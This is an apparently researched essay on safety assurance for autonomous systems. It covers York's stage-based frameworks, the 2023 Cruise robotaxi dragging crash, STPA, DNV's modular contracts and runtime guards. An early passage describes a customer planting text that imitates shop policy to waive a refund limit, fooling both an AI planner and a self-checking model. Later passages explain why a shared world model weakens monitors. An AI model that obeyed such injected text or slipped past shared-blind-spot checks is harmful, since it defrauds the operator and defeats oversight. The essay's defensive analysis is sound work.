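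Some failures occur only when agents interact. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent could pass its own tests at every stage of the loop, and an assessor would find the conflict only by examining how the two coordinate.

### One model as interpreter, planner and checker

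In the table, the customer and the shop's software validate the refund. The shop could instead instruct the model to check each refund against the policy before issuing it. The same model would then interpret the request, plan the response and approve its own plan.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues recorded a failure that shows why a model can find it hard to catch its own mistakes. A customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy allowed one exchange per order and required the agent to list all the items to be exchanged first. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had this rule in its instructions but exchanged one item straight away, so it could not exchange the other. To catch the mistake in a review, the model would have had to apply the rule it had just overlooked.

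Al-Refai and colleagues report that agents that write reflections on their failures can succeed more often on later attempts. But the reflections are only as reliable as the agent's diagnosis of what went wrong, and when the evaluator is a language model, it may reinforce a wrong judgement. An assessor should therefore not treat the model's approval as independent evidence that its plan was right.

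Deliberate deception makes the problem worse. A customer could include a sentence in her message that imitates the shop's policy and waives the refund limit. In their Schneier on Security essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out that language models have no built-in way to mark some text as more trustworthy than the rest. The sentence that misleads the planner can therefore mislead the checker too. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that AI cannot be used to check inputs securely. That conclusion is too strong for a checker that sees only the order record and the proposed refund, because the customer's sentence never reaches it. Such a checker may still share the planner's blind spots if the two models had similar training.

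Another option is a "governor", a separate agent that approves or rejects each proposed action. *Autonomous Systems Architectures* gives the example of a governor for military drones that blocks plans it classifies as unethical. In the shop, ordinary code could do part of this job by checking in the database that the shop has delivered the order, that the refund does not exceed the price and that the card belongs to the customer. The code would not have to rely on the model for these facts.

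The customer's consent is harder to check because it exists only in the conversation. If the governor accepts the model's report that she agreed, it is relying on the interpretation it was supposed to check. A confirmation button would create a separate record of her consent. To check whether a customer's photograph shows a broken bottle, a person or another model would have to look at it too.

Using one model for every stage also makes failures harder to locate. Suppose a customer writes that she wants to keep the bottle after all, and the agent returns it anyway. The assessor can see the customer's message and the agent's tool call, but cannot tell from them whether the model misread the message or read it correctly and chose the wrong action.

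The designers could make the model fill in a form before it acts, stating which item the customer means and what she wants done with it. The assessor could then compare the form with the conversation, but the model might still act on something other than what it wrote. Learned systems may not contain separate stages at all. Either way, the designers can create a real boundary between understanding and deciding by passing the form, without the conversation, to a second program that makes the decision. The second program won't have any information the form leaves out. For example, if the form has no space to record that a customer has changed her mind, the program will still return her bottle.

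## Safety cases built on the stages

McDermid and colleagues at York attach five safety processes to their loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. These processes add to ordinary safety engineering, which is still needed for hazards such as burst tyres and electrical fires.

| Process | What engineers examine | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| SACE (safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments) | The whole system and the place where it operates | A safety case for the system |
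| SAUS (safety assurance of understanding in autonomous systems) | Sensing and understanding | Requirements on the world model |
| SADA (safety assurance of decision-making in autonomous systems) | Deciding and acting | Requirements on decisions |
| AMLAS (assurance of machine learning for use in autonomous systems) | Each machine-learned component | A safety case for the component |
| SOCA (social acceptability of autonomous systems) | Benefits, harms and fairness | An ethical argument, which helps to settle how safe the system must be |

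### The whole system in its environment

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work on the whole system into eight phases. York first issued the guidance in 2022, and the current version, from July 2026, mainly revises the last phase. Several examples in the guidance concern a robot that delivers packages in an office.

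1. Operating context. Engineers state what the robot does by itself and write an operational domain model, which describes the conditions in which it must be safe. "Walls" is too coarse an entry for an office, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a glass wall. Too much detail also causes trouble, because the number of combinations to analyse grows quickly.
2. Hazardous scenarios. They list dangerous combinations of a situation, a state of the environment and a decision. In one, the robot is following its route, an object is in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction.
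3. Safe operating concept. They specify how the whole system must behave to make those scenarios safe enough. These requirements concern behaviour that somebody outside could observe, so one may state how far a car stays behind the car in front but may not mention its braking system. The concept can also define a reduced operating domain for difficult conditions. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue to a safe place at low speed.
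4. Safety requirements. They turn each requirement on the system into requirements on its subsystems, and then on smaller parts. At every level they have to justify that the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones.
5. Design. They justify the design at each level, including any monitor that checks the robot's behaviour while it runs and any backup components, which should not share the weaknesses of the originals.
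6. Hazardous failures. They work upward from the chosen components and ask how each could fail dangerously, even in a design that meets every requirement so far. They might discover that the robot's object detector misses glass walls and add a different type of sensor.
7. Operation out of context. They show that the system can tell when it is leaving its operating domain and that it has a way to limit the risk. A farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow needs a way to deal with sleet.
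8. Verification. They test the system, simulate it or prove mathematically that it meets its requirements. A proof covers every case in a model of the system, but the model may omit something that matters in the real one.

At the end of each phase, engineers complete a part of the safety case by filling in a pattern, an argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. They draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, with goals as rectangles, evidence as circles and context as lozenges. A small black square marks an "assurance claim point", where a further argument for confidence is needed. One such square concerns the list of hazardous scenarios, because the robot could cope with every scenario on the list and still be unsafe if the list leaves some out.

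SACE states that it covers only the work before deployment, addresses one system at a time, and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

### Wrong beliefs and bad decisions

In the second phase, engineers compare the real state of the environment with what the system believes and with each decision it could take. The table adapts part of Hawkins and colleagues' analysis of the office robot.

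| Object in the way? | Does the robot believe so? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Go round it | Safe |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

A robot may hit an object because it was unaware of it, or because it was aware of it and drove on. The two collisions would look identical to a bystander, but a better object detector could prevent only the first. SAUS deals with the wrong belief in the first case, and SADA with the bad decision in the second.

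Molloy and McDermid (2022) present the hazard study for SAUS in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*. They look for ways the world model could be wrong, because decisions depend on it alone. They call a world model that differs significantly from reality a "hazardous internal system state". Small differences are unavoidable because every sensor has limited precision and every calculation takes time.

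Molloy and McDermid's method adapts the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical industry developed for pipework. Chemical engineers apply guidewords such as "more" and "less" to the flow in a pipe and ask what would follow. Molloy and McDermid apply them to what a vehicle perceives. "No" means the system misses something relevant, such as a pedestrian. "As well as" means it finds something that is not there, as when a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck. "Other than" covers wrong classifications, such as when a Tesla identified the moon as an amber traffic light. They also added "intermittent", for an object that the system detects in some images and misses in others, or keeps reclassifying.

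Analysts choose a driving scenario and a piece of information, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and apply each guideword to it. For each deviation they record the possible causes, the consequences and any requirement that would reduce the risk. The guideword "reverse" gives a negative distance, which is impossible for a vehicle ahead, so the software should reject it. Even requirements that seem this obvious are worth identifying. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

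In SADA, analysts look for decisions that would be dangerous even with a perfect world model. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, an insulin pump correctly registers a rise in the patient's blood sugar but keeps the infusion rate the same, so improving the sensor would not help the patient.

### From a stopping distance to two requirements

Suppose that a driverless car travels at up to 13 metres per second (47 km/h) on dry streets, and that its safe operating concept requires it to stop before reaching anyone standing in its lane. Let v be its speed, τ the delay before the brakes take hold and b the deceleration. The stopping distance is

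d = vτ + v²/(2b)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 6.5 metres before it starts to slow and 14.1 metres while braking, or about 20.6 metres in all. The engineers might add 2 metres so that the car stops short of the person and 1 metre for errors in the person's estimated position, for a total of 23.6 metres.

The requirement on understanding could then be that the world model shall contain any person standing in the lane, with a position error of at most 1 metre, before the car comes within 24 metres of them. If the software needs 0.3 seconds of images to recognise a person, the car travels another 3.9 metres in that time, so the person has to be in clear view of the camera at about 28 metres.

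The requirement on deciding could be that the car shall brake at 6 m/s² whenever the world model places a person in the lane within 0.5v + v²/12 + 3 metres of the car.

Either half can fail while the other works. If the person enters the world model only at 18 metres, the car brakes immediately and still hits them at about 5.6 m/s. If the world model is perfect but the designers delay braking until 15 metres to avoid jolting the passengers, the car hits the person at about 8.2 m/s.

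A safety case could divide the main goal by stage. The operating domain, including the dry road, would be its context.

| Goal | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops before reaching anyone standing in its lane | Track trials of the whole car with dummies | Real streets are more cluttered than the track |
| The world model contains the person before the car is within 24 m | The guideword study, and trials with people of different heights in different clothes and light | The people in the trials are easier to see than those on the street |
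| The car brakes whenever the rule requires it | Inspection of the code, a proof, and simulations with a correct world model | The proof leaves out a delay that exists in the car |
| The brakes reach 6 m/s² within 0.5 s | Brake tests with worn tyres and a full load | The road is wet |

The goal for the world model is probably the hardest to support. Suppose the camera takes 20 images a second, which gives the software six images in its 0.3 seconds. Suppose also that the software misses a person in 5 per cent of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss the person in all six only once in 64 million encounters. But somebody in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge is about as hard to see in the sixth image as in the first. The evidence should therefore count missed people as well as missed images.

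Rain would force the engineers to revise both requirements. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 27.6 metres to stop from 13 m/s. Lowering the operating domain's speed limit to 11 m/s brings the distance back to about 20.6 metres. However, the original braking rule assumes a dry road, so at 11 m/s the car would start braking at 18.6 metres, too late to stop. To fix this problem in the deciding stage, the engineers have to add a requirement to the understanding stage: the world model must include whether the road is wet, so that the braking rule can use it.

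### Machine-learned components

Nobody can train a neural network directly on the 24-metre requirement, which does not mention machine learning. AMLAS addresses this problem. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six phases: defining the component's role, setting requirements for the learned model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. The paper's worked example is a stop-sign detector.

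The detector must correctly find a stop sign in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of it, a requirement derived from the car's speed and braking, among other things. False detections must occur in fewer than 1 per cent of images. At 20 images a second, a detector that only just met this limit would report a non-existent sign about once every five seconds. The decision software would therefore have to wait for several detections before stopping the car, which would cover some of the 80 metres in the meantime.

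The developers then need a measure they can train and test against. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates them. They recognise that engineers must also show a model with this score meets the original requirements. That could be difficult, because a detector can score well on average by recognising close, clear signs while missing many distant ones.

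The data need their own requirements. In the example, the car will drive in the UK but the pictures come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads do not use. They also add synthetic pictures of heavy rain because the data contain too few. For verification, they use a separate set of pictures chosen to include many hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. The developers may also have to compress the model to fit the car's computer. Compression can make the model less accurate, so they repeat the tests on that computer.

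AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with large language models. An assessor of the refund agent could therefore use AMLAS's structure but would have to work out much of the evidence without its guidance.

### How safe is safe enough

According to McDermid and colleagues, SOCA extends the safety case to ethics, with principles that cover benefits, harms, human autonomy and justice, supplemented by transparency. Its conclusions help determine what counts as acceptably safe, which SACE takes as given.

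Even for self-driving cars, there is no agreed standard for how safe they must be. Hawkins and colleagues report that a UK Law Commission consultation offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and safer than the average driver. None won a majority. They also note that the engineers who judge a car's risk acceptable are usually not the people who bear it.

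An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Suppose the car's detector recognises adults at 30 metres but small children only at 20. The car could have a lower overall accident rate than human drivers and still be unable, at 13 m/s, to stop in time for a child. An ethical objection to that distribution would become a technical requirement that the detector meet the 24-metre limit for children separately.

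### Who has used the framework

Most of the experience so far is with AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues report its use on the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together, which proved a significant challenge. The AI Clinician learns by reinforcement, from rewards instead of labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS still needs adapting for that kind of learning.

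York researchers and the satellite company Craft Prospect applied AMLAS to a system that detects wildfires from orbit, where the two main hazards were missing a real fire and reporting a false one. A team that included none of AMLAS's developers used it on automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and emphasised the value of iteration and simulation. In April 2026, Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales, discussed aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS in the talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*.

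The most informative result comes from a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, its users encountered a hazard that the original analysis had missed: the system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The engineers then re-examined their hazard analysis. The case shows that people can use the method to respond to hazards it did not reveal beforehand.

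There is less to report about the other processes. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) builds on SACE's principles, but its trains are still at the concept stage. Molloy and McDermid were trying their hazard study on a small delivery robot in a university building.

The studies show that engineers can follow the processes and produce safety cases with them. None compares the accident records of systems developed with and without the framework, so they provide no evidence that it reduces accidents. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability", and McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs.

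*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists complaints that safety cases in general are prone to confirmation bias, lack guidance on building good arguments and deal poorly with uncertainty. York's patterns provide the missing guidance, and the black squares at least show where confidence needs support. But the patterns could make confirmation bias worse, because an engineer with a blank to fill will look for evidence that fits it. SACE requires independent reviewers for the design, which offers some protection.

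### What a perfect world model leaves out

Analysing decisions as if the world model were perfect can hide interactions between the stages. When the car in the example brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera tilts toward the road. If the person's upper body leaves the picture, the detector may stop detecting them. The braking rule then releases the brakes and the nose rises. The person reappears and the car brakes again, now several metres closer to them.

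An analyst using SADA would not find this fault, because a perfect world model never loses track of the person. An analyst using SAUS might record "intermittent", but trials at constant speed would not show that braking causes the interruptions. The table of beliefs and decisions would not help much either, because the fault develops over several moments and each row describes only one.

The York researchers reply that the separate analyses are steps in a larger process. Engineers can return from any phase of SACE to an earlier one, as they did when the wet road meant adding a fact to the world model. In the sixth phase they work upward from real components, so someone who knows where the camera is mounted may ask how braking affects its view. The design could then keep the brakes on for a second after the last sighting. Hawkins and colleagues also expect the underlying safety process to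 include a search for common causes of failure, and they include tests of the complete system, where a dummy on a track might expose the fault.

This answers the criticism that York ignores interactions, but it does not guarantee that anyone will find them. Iteration helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and a bottom-up analysis that takes one component at a time can miss a fault that occurs when every component works as designed. Molloy and McDermid leave common causes of failure in perception to further study, and observe that failures in deployed systems interact in complex ways. When York launched SACE, Richard Hawkins said in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* that assurance must include the interactions between actors in the environment. A car and a cyclist interact in this way, but the dipping camera involves an interaction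 inside the car. An engineer is more likely to find it by starting from the whole braking manoeuvre than from either requirement alone.

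## Errors that cross stages

An agent can be unreliable even if each of its stages is reliable. Suppose each of four stages gives the right output in 99.9 per cent of cycles, and errors are independent. The probability that all four are right in a given cycle is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6 per cent, and the probability of 100 cycles without an error is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. A delivery robot that completes ten cycles a second would complete 100 cycles in ten seconds.

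The 67 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent. If every error fell in a different run, 60 per cent of runs would be error-free. If all the errors fell in the same runs, 99.9 per cent would be. An assessor cannot determine where in this range the robot lies by testing the stages separately.

Most errors also do no harm. Suppose the robot hits something only after three wrong cycles in a row, and a cycle is wrong if any of its stages is wrong. The table compares three hypothetical robots whose stages all score 99.9 per cent when tested separately.

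| How the errors behave | Runs of 100 cycles without error | Runs with three wrong cycles in a row |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 67% | About 6 in a million |
| They all occur in one run in 100, where all four stages fail together in a tenth of the cycles | 99% | About 8 in 10,000 |
| After a wrong cycle, the next is wrong nine times in ten | 67% | About 27 in 100 |

With independent errors, the robot usually recovers when its next picture arrives, a tenth of a second later. Correlated errors, such as those that fog causes, make error-free runs more common but collisions more than a hundred times as frequent. In the last row, feedback amplifies errors. For example, a wrong turn might leave the robot facing a low sun, which spoils its next picture too. Tests that give each stage a fresh, correct input would miss this feedback.

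### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by the company Cruise ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent into the technical causes. Koopman (2024) used both to reconstruct the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

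The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The taxi detected her, classified her correctly and predicted that she would leave its lane before it arrived. The prediction was right, but the taxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in front of the Nissan, which hit her without braking and threw her into the taxi's path.

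The taxi's software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding, but it checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's own. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her intermittently and then not at all, though it still detected something in the road ahead. The taxi began braking a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

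Exponent concluded that this collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the first one. But by its own calculations, a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before impact, so reacting to that collision would seem to have left the taxi enough time. Koopman concludes that the taxi could have stopped in time.

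The worst error came next, when the software wrongly recorded a side impact. To choose a response, it had to determine which side of the taxi had been hit, and it relied on the woman's last tracked position. The taxi's body hid most of her from its lidar, leaving only a raised leg, bent toward the neighbouring lane, in view. The software therefore located her beside the taxi.

The taxi was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over after a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify that position as a stopping place. The taxi halted 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and set off again a twentieth of a second later, with her underneath.

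Feedback eventually limited the harm. Her body resisted the taxi's motion and made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the taxi because the wheel speeds did not match. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software never detected a person, although a side camera had her legs in view throughout.

The taxi misidentified the type of impact and then made the decision its designers had specified for the type it had identified. According to Exponent, unreliable object classification made no difference to what the taxi did after the crash, because it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. A better pedestrian classifier, which an assessor might have requested after reading in the log that the taxi had lost track of a pedestrian, would therefore not have changed its response. The taxi needed the pedestrian's position, but its own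 movement had put her where its sensors were weakest, so an action in one cycle degraded sensing in the next.

The decision rule was also questionable. Koopman calls it poor design to let a taxi move by itself after hitting what it presumes is a person. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already dragging the pedestrian. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the taxi wait for their confirmation before moving. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company described the defect as pulling over when the vehicle should have stayed still.

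### Hazards in which no part fails

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. But a part that works as designed can still contribute to a crash if the design is inadequate. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of hazard and defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies".

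An insufficiency can lie in the specification of what the vehicle should do, such as a rule that a taxi should pull over after hitting a presumed pedestrian. Software with no faults would still follow that rule. An insufficiency can also lie in an electrical or electronic element that is inadequately specified or does not perform well enough, such as a collision detector that cannot locate somebody lying close to the bumper. The mislabelled map looks more like an ordinary mistake, although Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable and that the system has to withstand them. The distinction affects what an assessor looks for, because a search for broken parts would have found at most the map error.

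STPA is a way to look for such hazards before an accident. It covers accidents that result from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed" (STPA Handbook, quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025). Once analysts have drawn the control loops, they ask when each command a controller can give would be an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that the controller may be a program, a person, a team or a language-model agent.

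A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the command "move off after a collision", they might be:

- The controller does not give it when it is needed: the taxi stays on a level crossing while a train approaches.
- The controller gives it when it is dangerous: somebody is under the taxi.
- The controller gives it at the wrong time: the taxi moves before remote staff have seen the video.
- The command lasts too long or ends too soon: the taxi keeps going after its wheels begin to slip.

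The Cruise taxi moved off with somebody underneath, before anybody had looked, and came to rest five seconds after a wheel began to spin.

Analysts next work out how each unsafe command could arise. They also invert each hazard to produce a constraint. The hazard "the taxi moves with a person underneath" becomes "the taxi must not move unless it has established that nobody is underneath". This constraint does not mention the side of the impact. An engineer who started from it would have had to ask how the taxi could detect a person underneath, and might have found that it had no reliable way to do so.

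According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through such an accident. Analysts using STPA need to imagine only a person under a taxi, however she got there, so they don't have to foresee the Nissan's role. But STPA gives no probabilities, so it can identify the danger of moving off but cannot estimate how often a stationary taxi would cause a worse accident.

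### Starting with the people affected

A stationary taxi also blocks the road. Koopman suspects that the pullover rule was partly a response to public criticism of Cruise for stranding its taxis in traffic. After a crash, a person in front of the taxi needs it to stay still, but a fire crew behind it needs it to move, and this conflict does not belong to any one stage of the loop.

DNV's recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) begins with conflicts between stakeholders' concerns. Assessors identify the stakeholders, including bystanders, and turn their concerns into claims about the whole system. They then plan how to support each claim, gather evidence and judge whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. Hafver presents assurance as a basis for agreeing on trade-offs when concerns conflict, as privacy and accuracy often do.

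Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of the practice, explains why DNV does not begin with the AI component. A component's accuracy or robustness matters to people because of how it affects the rest of the system, which depends on how much authority and autonomy the component has. A collision detector that gets the side wrong in one crash in fifty would be a nuisance if it only filled in an accident form, but the Cruise taxi's detector helped determine whether the taxi moved.

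DNV divides the work among organisations. Each assures its own part and produces an assurance module, a self-contained piece of the argument. Assurance contracts keep the modules consistent with one another. In an example from DNV's *AssuranceOps*, the argument is that a ship can navigate safely in fog because its vision model handles reduced visibility and its navigation system remains robust in those conditions. But suppose the vision model reliably detects small boats at 300 metres in fog, while the navigation system can avoid any boat detected at 400 metres or more. Both teams could report success and the ship could still hit a boat. The argument also needs a claim that the vision model detects boats early enough for this navigation system on this ship.

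Such a claim can stop being true. In March 2026, DNV (2026) announced a position paper of nearly the same name, which argues that a single assessment is not enough for systems whose models, data and surroundings change. DNV wants continuous assurance, with monitoring during operation and regular updates to the evidence. If the ship's owner retrains the vision model, someone must repeat the tests at 300 metres and recheck that the distance suits the navigation system, but the evidence about the hull remains valid.

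DNV sells assurance, so it has an obvious interest in making it continuous. Its argument for continuous assurance is sound for systems that change, but DNV overstates it. When it launched the recommended practice, DNV (2023) warned that a certificate, normally valid for three to five years, "could be invalidated with each collected data point". A model with fixed weights does not change when a camera takes another picture. The picture may show that the surroundings have changed, which is a good reason to monitor them, but most pictures will not.

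### Guarding a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also warn that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between parts that work correctly. They attribute many such failures to a system boundary drawn too narrowly. But they add that current AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure by themselves, and most of their report is about those components.

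Critical computer systems may need failure rates below one in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot demonstrate such a rate, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding currently infeasible for learned components. They propose trusting these components as little as possible and surrounding them with guards, simpler systems that check the components' behaviour during operation and intervene when necessary. Engineers can assure the guards by conventional means.

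As with the refund agent's checker, the benefit of a guard depends on what it shares with the component it checks. Suppose a learned planner gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 decisions, and a guard stops all but one in 1,000 of those commands. One dangerous command in a million decisions gets through. Now suppose that nine out of ten dangerous commands result from a wrong world model, and that an equally well-built guard consults the same world model. It will approve all of those, so it stops only about a tenth of the dangerous commands, and about 900 get through in a million decisions.

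Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a driverless car needs to know where the other vehicles are, and that finding out usually takes machine learning. They propose building guards in layers. The first layer may use learned perception, provided that simpler or different systems guard it in turn and that the last guards are conventional. They also recommend making the layers diverse, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.

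Some guards need very little perception. The Cruise taxi detected a collision but got the point of impact wrong. A guard that kept the brakes on after any collision until a person had checked the video would not have needed the point of impact or the map's lane data. It would also have held the taxi in place after every minor scrape, even if the taxi was blocking an ambulance. A failed train is usually safe once it has halted, but choosing a safe state for a taxi requires knowledge of the street as well as the taxi, so a guard does not replace the analysis of the whole system.

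### Why whole-system claims still need dividing

Defenders of stage-based assurance can reply that claims about a whole system are often too broad to test. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This constraint, like the claim that a floor cleaner is safe around people, can't be tested until somebody specifies which safeguards and capabilities to compare, and how.

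DNV's own experience supports this reply. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) report in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* that a DNV team tried to write a single assurance case for the safe navigation of an autonomous passenger ferry and found it impractical. The argument needed too many elements and dependencies, and responsibility was split among several companies that did not necessarily want to share their details with each other. The team therefore divided the problem into parts.

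The parts turned out to resemble the stages of the loop. The table simplifies their contracts. Each contract pairs a set of assumptions A with a guarantee G, and a part satisfies its contract if G holds whenever all the assumptions in A hold.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles look and behave as expected in that location | Data on obstacles and on the ferry's own state |
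| Motion planning and control | It receives data on all obstacles and on the ferry, has a valid route and safe distance, and the positioning system carries out its commands | The next target that keeps the ferry safe |
| Dynamic positioning | It receives a target | The ferry reaches the target |

This differs from a list of tested stages because assessors also gather evidence about the links between components. For each component, they ask whether its guarantee could fail even if its assumptions were true. For each link, they ask whether one component could keep its guarantee while the assumption that relies on it was false. Suppose the awareness component's contract assumes that the harbour contains only boats and buoys, and somebody goes swimming. The component can satisfy its contract without reporting the swimmer, because that assumption is now false. But the planner's contract assumes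 that it has data on all obstacles, so the ferry may hit the swimmer even though neither team has broken its contract.

The links can involve a lot of work. In an example from McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, a system with three components needs four modules for the system and its components and another four for the links. Dividing the argument into modules also makes changes easier to manage. If a supplier replaces a component, the assessor has to examine the new component and its links, but the arguments for the other components can stay as they are.

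The same method might have exposed the weakness in the Cruise taxi. Its collision detector relied on the assumption that an object's last tracked position was its real position, but the tracking software could not guarantee this for a person low down and close to the bumper.

However, somebody must first write down the assumptions. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that judging whether a list of assumptions is complete requires strong knowledge of the technology, which emerges only from assuring the whole system. They therefore want assessors to use a model of the whole system, such as an STPA control diagram, alongside the contracts. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (2024) adds simulation to formal checks of the contracts. Simulation can reveal an unwritten assumption, but only if somebody includes the relevant situation, such as a swimmer in the harbour.

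## Whether the stages can be found inside learned systems

The ferry's contracts work because its awareness component passes data on obstacles to the planner, and an assessor can compare that data with the actual obstacles in the harbour. York's hazard study for perception similarly needs a point in the system where perception ends and decision begins, and the data passed between them must be readable.

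Engineers can build a system with separate parts for understanding and deciding, but they can also train one that avoids swimmers without any list of obstacles inside it. The trained system would still perform both functions, since its course would depend on where the swimmers were, but it would lack a structural division into parts that correspond to them.

### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the division was a poor way to build robots. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), he described the usual design as a series of stages, from perception through modelling, planning and task execution to motor control. Engineers had to build every stage before the robot could do anything, and changing one could force changes in the stages next to it. Brooks divided the robot by behaviour instead. The lowest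 layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer ran from sensors to motors, and a higher layer could override signals in a lower one.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that AI researchers had been doing the hardest part themselves. They would describe a chair to a program as something a person can sit or stand on, leave out everything else about the room, and let the program reason about the description. Brooks thought that working out what matters in a scene was the essence of intelligence, and he saw "no clean division between perception (abstraction) and reasoning in the real world". He also thought that a robot did better to "use the world as its own model" by looking again whenever it needed to know something. *Intelligence without Reason*, from the same year, uses the name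 "sense-model-plan-act framework" for the approach he was criticizing.

Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from offices. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped, and its hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The hand did not need a message that a can was there. If Herbert had picked up somebody's glass, it would have done so because the glass broke the beam, as a can would. An assessor could have said that Herbert mistook the glass for a can, but she would not have found that belief anywhere in the robot.

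Robots like Herbert show that useful behaviour does not require separate stages for perception, reasoning and action, though other capable systems may still have them. Roboticists later put planners back on top of reactive layers, in the three-layer designs that Gat describes. An assessor can also divide her work by Brooks's layers. She can test obstacle avoidance as a whole, from sonar to wheels, before the engineers add wandering. She may have to repeat the test afterwards, because the new layer can override the old one.

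### From camera to steering

Machine learning can remove the division between stages as a side effect, whereas Brooks removed it deliberately. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), by Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a neural network trained to turn images from a front-facing camera into steering commands. The training data paired images of the road with human drivers' steering. The network learned to respond to the edges of the road, although nobody had labelled them.

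The engineers intended the early layers of the network to extract features of the road and the later layers to steer. They acknowledged that, because they trained the whole network together, they could not say where feature extraction ended and steering began. Training reduced only the difference between the network's steering and the driver's, so no layer had to contain a complete description of the road.

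The road tests did not separate the two jobs either. NVIDIA deducted six seconds of autonomy each time the human driver had to take over, and reported about 98 per cent autonomy on a typical drive. That works out at about one takeover every five minutes. The figure does not distinguish cases where the network missed the edge of the road from cases where it registered the edge but steered badly.

Experiments can reveal some of what a learned system responds to. In a follow-up from 2017, Bojarski and colleagues identified the parts of each image that most affected the network's steering, such as lane markings and other cars, and shifted only those parts sideways. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. The network evidently relied on those parts, although the test does not show that it represented cars as a distinct kind of object.

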